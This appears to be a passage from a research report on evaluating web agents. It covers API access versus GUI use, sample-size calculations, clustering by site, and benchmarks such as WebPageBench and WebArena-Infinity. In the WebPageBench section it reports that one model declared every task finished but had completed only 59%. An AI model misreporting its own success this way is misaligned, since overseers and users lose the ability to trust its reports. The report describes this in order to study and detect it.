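The projection's weakest assumption is that h and b stay the same on real sites. Both also depend heavily on the scaffold. If WALT's 52.9% success rate without tools carried over instead, WALT would succeed on 42% of tasks at the same reach rate without using any APIs. The hybrid agent would succeed on only 40% even if every site had a usable API.

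Bai and colleagues report that GPT-5-Thinking scored 29.8% on their unseen sites, which is close to the projection. The agreement is little evidence for the projection, because the tasks, agent and grading all differ.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

To compare two conditions, researchers can estimate the number of tasks per condition as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical success rate and d is the smallest difference evaluators want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Detecting a 10-point difference near a 40% success rate requires n = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.01, or about 376 tasks per condition. Detecting a 5-point difference requires four times as many.

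By this formula, a benchmark with about 150 tasks, such as ClawBench or WebPageBench, can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. For WebArena's 764 single-site tasks, the minimum is about 7 points.

The test of API access should use only sites that have an API. By the same formula, detecting the gain in a random mix of sites where APIs add 2.1 points would take more than 7,000 tasks per condition.

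All these numbers are correct only if the tasks are independent, but tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a fifth of sites block every attempt and the agent completes half the tasks on the rest. Its overall success rate is 40%, and the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks on the same site is 1/6. With m tasks per site, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)/6 times as many tasks.

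| Tasks per site | Tasks per condition | Sites per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 376 | 376 |
| 2 | 439 | 219 |
| 5 | 627 | 125 |
| 10 | 940 | 94 |
| 20 | 1,567 | 78 |

More tasks can't make up for too few sites. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of tasks on five sites would be equivalent to only about 30 independent tasks. ClawBench, with 153 tasks on 144 sites, has a much better ratio of sites to tasks for this purpose than WebArena, but it has too few tasks.

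Running the same tasks in both conditions helps a lot because it cancels out each site's overall difficulty. If the two conditions give different outcomes on 30% of tasks, about 230 independent tasks are enough to detect a 10-point difference. Researchers would still need many sites, since an API may help much more on one site than on another. They can't pair tasks this way when comparing sites that have an API with sites that don't, so the table above is the better guide for that comparison.

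### What three explanations predict

The hybrid agent's WebArena score could mainly reflect its API access or its general competence. On real sites, access barriers could matter more than either. The table shows what each explanation predicts, where "large" means at least 10 points.

| Result | Score reflects API access | Score reflects general competence | Access barriers dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
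| Drop on WebArena when the API is blocked | Large | Small | No prediction, since WebArena has no bot defenses |
| Gain from API access on unseen sites that offer it | Large, even with defenses off | Small | Large only where the API avoids a defense or login |
| Drop on unseen sites when defenses are on | Small | Small | Large |
| Best predictor of success on sites without APIs | GUI-only score | Hybrid score, about as good as the GUI-only score | Reach rate |

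There is already a partial answer for the first row. GPT-5's score fell substantially without APIs, but it kept most of its score, so both API access and general competence contribute to the WebArena result. How much each matters on other sites is still unknown.

The results might fit none of the three columns. If blocking the API and turning on defenses each lowered the agent's scores only slightly, but it did far worse on unseen sites, the likely cause would be harder tasks and pages, or tuning to WebArena.

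### Objections to the experiment

Live sites change, so nobody could repeat the second stage exactly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for ClawBench. Researchers can limit the problem by running all conditions for a task close together and in random order, so that a redesign during the study would affect every condition about equally. A person should also complete each task just before and after the agent's runs, to confirm that it is still possible. The absolute scores would still go out of date, but the differences between conditions would be valid for the test period.

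Researchers should exclude sites that forbid automated testing, unless the owners consent, and publish how many they excluded. An agent that follows the same rules can't help its user on those sites either, so any estimate of the reach rate should include that number.

Copies can partly replace the missing sites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning* describes VeriEnv, in which a coding agent rebuilds a website from screenshots, including its server and database. VeriEnv has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks with automatic checks. *WebAnything* (2026) also describes how to build local copies of chosen websites. Researchers can test browsing safely on these copies, but can't use them to measure how often the original site would block the agent.

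A stronger objection is that banning APIs penalizes a legitimate skill on sites with usable APIs. An agent that finds a documented endpoint and uses it correctly is doing what a good programmer would do, and users have no reason to prefer that it click. A leaderboard that banned APIs everywhere would therefore be a poor guide for people who work on sites like GitLab. In this experiment, the score with APIs blocked supplements the full score and need not be used to rank agents.

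### Changing one control at a time with WebPageBench

Emelyanov and colleagues built WebPageBench to find out whether an agent failed because it misunderstood a task or because it couldn't operate a particular control. It has six mock websites in Russian, including a marketplace, a rail ticket service and a hotel search. The sites imitate real platforms but have no brand names or familiar addresses, so a model can't easily rely on what it remembers about a famous site.

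People wrote 65 of the 152 tasks. The other 87 are variants of 25 of those 65, with the same instructions and the same conditions for success. In one pair, the user wants a train ticket for October 4, 2026. One version has a pop-up calendar where the agent clicks the day, and the other has a date field the agent must fill in with the right format. Twelve of the variants only switch to a dark theme.

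Each page records what happens as typed events, such as choosing a city or adding a certain quantity of an item to the basket. A run succeeds if the recorded events meet all the task's conditions, so the benchmark doesn't need a language model as a judge. Checking the events also exposes false reports of success. In one scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task finished but had completed only 59% of them.

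The difference between an agent's scores on the original tasks and on their variants measures how sensitive the agent is to a control. This would help measure transfer, because on a site without an API the agent has to use whatever controls the pages have. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published these differences yet. Their leaderboard combines originals and variants, and each score comes from a single run.

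WebPageBench would need changes before it could test hybrid agents. Its pages produce the events that record success, so an API call that bypassed them would leave no record. The sites also keep baskets and logins in the browser's storage, with no server-side copy for an API to change. Researchers could add server-side event records and storage, then make API access another setting to turn on or off. Without these changes, the benchmark is better suited to the GUI-only condition. It has no bot defenses, real payments or changing content.

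### Using generated sites

*WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) addresses the small number of websites in WebArena with a system that generates web applications from material such as user manuals. The system produced 10 applications with 1,260 tasks, on which agents had notably lower success rates than on benchmarks built by hand. The lower rates may mean that the tasks capture real complexity, but flaws in the generated sites could also cause them.

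According to the WebArena (2026) project's software instructions, coding agents build each application with access to its internal workings, while browser agents test it through its pages. The system repeats this process to fix problems and writes programs that check whether a task has succeeded. Researchers can generate a new application after a model's release, so the model can't have trained on that exact site, but its training may still have covered the product that the application imitates, such as Gmail.

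With generated sites, researchers could also decide at random which ones get a documented API and a token. Owners of real sites choose whether to offer an API, so sites with and without one may differ in many other ways. With enough randomly assigned sites, any consistent difference in the agent's gains between the two groups would come from the API.

How a generator builds its sites affects what such a test can measure. *WebForge* (2026) presents static sites that store shopping carts and form entries in the browser. These sites fit the no-API condition because they have no server-side cart for a script to change. Microsoft's *Echoverse* generates applications with a server and a database, which suit comparing runs with and without API access. Microsoft also warns that shallow copies omit permissions, shared data and audit histories, which account for much of the difficulty of real systems.

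Some evidence suggests that skills learned on generated sites carry over to live ones. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that training agents on its generated sites significantly improved their results on Online-Mind2Web. That supports using generated sites for training, but it doesn't show that an agent's score on them predicts its score on live sites. To test that, researchers would have to run the same agents on both kinds of site. They would still need live sites to measure how often agents get blocked.
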